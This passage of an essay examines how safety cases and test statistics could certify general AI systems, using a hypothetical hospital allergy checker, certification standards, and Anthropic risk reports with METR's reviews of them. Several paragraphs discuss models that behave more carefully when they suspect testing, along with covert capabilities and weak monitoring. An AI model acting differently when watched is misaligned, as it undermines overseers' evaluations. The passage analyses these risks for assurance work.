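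Showing that a case has left nothing out is especially hard. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Rushby expects proving a list of hazards complete to be much harder than proving that each item on it is right.

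*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) sets a demanding standard for justification. It requires people to be so sure they have dealt with every doubt and objection that they can't imagine any new information changing their minds. This is close to Feldman and Conee's requirement that a person have no larger body of evidence against a belief, but it also covers evidence that nobody has yet. The allergy case might come near that standard after a few years of work. A case that a system reasons well about everything could hardly do so, because anyone can think of a subject the evaluators didn't try.

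Claiming less can make the standard easier to meet. Rushby gives the example of a car's brakes. A full simulation predicts the exact deceleration in any circumstances, but a safety case may need only the maximum stopping distance, and people can settle doubts about one distance more easily than doubts about a whole set of equations.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

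(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If an expert needed one minute to grade each answer, 3 million trials would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Even one failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

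The calculation shows that the hospital's evidence does not support its claim. The 30,000 test conflicts bound the rate of failing to recognize a conflict at 1 in 10,000, but the 1,000 staged warnings bound the rate of failing to deliver the warning at only 30 in 10,000. A patient is at risk if either part fails, so the combined bound is about 31 in 10,000, far above the rate the hospital claims. Because either bound may be wrong, confidence in the combined bound is lower, though still at least 90 per cent. This is a logic doubt, and an evaluator can find it without knowing anything about allergies. The hospital could either weaken its claim or test each part 60,000 times, which would bound each failure rate at 1 in 20,000 if no trial failed.

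A proof could save most of that work for the program that delivers warnings. Suppose engineers verify the program and are 90 per cent confident that it has no faults, but assume nothing about how often it would fail if it had one. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the next warning will fail is at most about 1 in 25,000, because a fault that caused frequent failures would probably have appeared in the trials, and one that caused rare failures would add little risk. Nobody has grounds for similar confidence that a language model is free of faults, so most of the 60,000 trials of its ability to recognize conflicts would still be necessary.

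All these figures assume that the trials resemble future use. Suppose the system never misses a conflict involving the drugs in the tests, but misses 5 per cent of those involving new drugs. If new drugs account for 1 per cent of next year's conflicts, the overall failure rate will be 5 in 10,000, five times the limit that 30,000 clean trials seemed to establish.

This problem arises constantly for a general system because its users keep bringing it new tasks. If testers spread 30,000 trials evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each kind would get 30 trials. Even if none of those 30 failed, they would only support an upper bound of about 1 in 10 on the failure rate for that kind. Showing that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 for every kind would take 30 million trials.

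The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they missed half of them, a run with no recorded failures would support a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

Systems that recognize tests are a more serious problem. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its results may not predict how it behaves at work. Running more trials doesn't help, because the model can be just as careful in those. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warned in March that test awareness might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Testers can reduce the problem by drawing trials from real use, as the hospital did with its notes, and by removing signs that a grader is watching, though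 they can seldom be sure they have removed them all.

### What certifiers and AI companies do now

Existing standards cover parts of the problem. Rushby notes that many guidelines for certifying software list the evidence a company must produce but do not state the claims or the argument. American aviation regulators funded research to write out the argument behind DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software.

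AI standards differ in what they require. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages the AI systems it builds or uses. An auditor who certifies a company under it vouches for procedures such as risk assessment, not for any model's answers. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, comes closer to Rushby's approach by requiring a safety case. But it sets no failure rate for products to meet, so someone still has to decide whether each safety case is good enough.

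AI companies have begun to write arguments of this kind about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rates this risk as very low but not fully negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

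Anthropic's August 2026 report is much longer, at 186 pages. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument for the new rating consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

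Four kinds of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, these models' own training, and an assessment of their alignment. But these may share a weakness. If a model behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested, it could mislead both the people who assessed it and people whose experience came from similar models. The claim that the threat analysis is sufficient raises Rushby's hardest question, which is whether the list of threats is missing anything.

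In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

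METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Its agreement is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the models were likely to cause a catastrophe in July 2026. It gives little reason to trust the models' reasoning, because a system can be harmless only because it lacks the ability to do harm. It will also stop being reassuring as models become more capable, unless evidence about their alignment and safeguards improves too.

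METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from AI systems automating research was very low but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate to establish it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

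Outsiders can't fully check these reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. By contrast, anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the Fermat proof.

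Even with full access, a reviewer of an AI company would have to work out many of the requirements during the inspection, without the kind of published standard that an aircraft inspector can check a wing against. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not yet make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control.

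### Who decides what "well-founded" means?

A certificate also needs a definition that can settle disagreements. In June 2026 Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed five criteria for judging definitions of AGI. Each definition gets a grade of low, partial or high on each criterion, with written reasons. The same criteria can be applied to a simple definition of "well-founded", such as "a general system is well-founded if experts accept the reasons that it gives":

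| Criterion | What it asks | Grade for the simple definition |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent people agree on whether a system passes? | Partial: a tester could poll experts, but there is no pass mark |
| Generality | Does it require a broad range of subjects, fixed in advance? | Low: a seller could choose favourable subjects |
| Explicitness on autonomy | Does it state whether the system must act on its own? | Low: it is silent about who sets the tasks and checks the work |
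| Reference standard | Does it state exactly what or whom the system must match? | Low: it does not specify which experts |
| Procedural stability | Will the same rule mean the same thing later? | Low: the experts and subjects can change after the results are known |

Naming the panel, the subjects and the pass mark in advance would raise most of these grades, but it would not make the definition good. For example, a panel of astrologers with a fixed list of questions could do well on all five criteria. Aguilera Briones states that the grades measure how well a definition settles public disputes, not whether it describes intelligence correctly. The same limit applies to definitions of good reasoning. The criteria can expose a vague definition, but we would still need an argument about what good reasoning requires.

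The stability criterion is particularly useful here because it guards against the drift in principles that Nikooroo and Engel's scheme allows. Aguilera Briones would require that changes be recorded and apply only to later results.

An audit separate from the grades records who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, what outside checks or appeals exist, and who may revise the rule. For the August risk report, Anthropic wrote the argument and the thresholds, assigned the rating, and has a commercial interest in a low one. METR provided an outside check, but Anthropic could block publication of the October review. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research between reports and listed the change in the new one.

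None of this proves the rating is wrong. Aguilera Briones holds that having an interest in a definition does not invalidate it, and that moving control of the definition from a company to a government may only change who has captured it. But the audit shows where independent evidence would be most valuable. The hospital would have a problem if the system's supplier had chosen the test notes, graded the answers and decided what counted as a miss, even if it did all of this honestly.

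Aguilera Briones also applied the criteria to several definitions of AGI, and none got the highest grade on all five. One claim was that systems were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many tasks. This claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. Under a definition that required the adult's full range of mental abilities, the same systems failed because of weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, and one person chose the definitions and assigned all the grades, so other people might grade them differently. Whatever the exact grades, changing the definition can reverse the verdict on the same system.

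How strict a definition should be also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones chose criteria for settling disputes, and notes that a definition meant to trigger early precautions should tolerate more false alarms. By contrast, a hospital buying a system would rather reject a good one than accept a bad one, so its definition of "well-founded" should be hard for a bad system to meet.

### One use at a time, or a general certificate?

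The case for certifying only bounded uses is strong. Each supporting claim in the hospital's argument depended on the job, which determined what counted as a conflict, where the notes came from and who received the warning. Without a specific job, testers don't know which trials to run or what counts as a failure. No list of the tasks people might give a general system would be complete either, so even the 30 million trials would not cover them all.

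A practical objection to certifying each use separately is that people buy a general system to do more than one job. A pharmacist who uses it to check allergies may later ask it about a child's dose, and a certificate for allergy checks gives no protection then unless the hospital blocks such questions. Certifying every use from scratch would also waste effort, because the proof about the program that delivers warnings could apply to many uses.

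Supporters of a general certificate can reply that trust comes in degrees. Yang and colleagues, for example, propose levels of trustworthy AGI, and a certifier could award a higher level as a system passed tests in more subjects. But a single grade can hide weak spots, as the overall calibration figure did for the model that was wrong about half of its drug doses. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine grades into one score for a similar reason.

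Some guarantees are general, however. A sound proof kernel accepts only valid proofs in any branch of mathematics, including those not yet invented. A system that released an answer only after such a kernel had accepted a proof from named premises would deserve a general certificate that its answers follow from those premises. Its usefulness could still vary by subject, since it might have to abstain from most medical questions but few algebraic ones. The premises would need separate checking in each subject.

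The bounded view therefore seems right for claims that rest on tests or on knowledge of a subject, while general certificates make sense for properties that someone can prove without reference to the subject. A sensible certificate would list the proved guarantees once, then give each tested use its own failure bound, date and remaining doubts. The pharmacist could then see that version 4 had passed 30,000 allergy trials and that nobody had tested its advice on children's doses.
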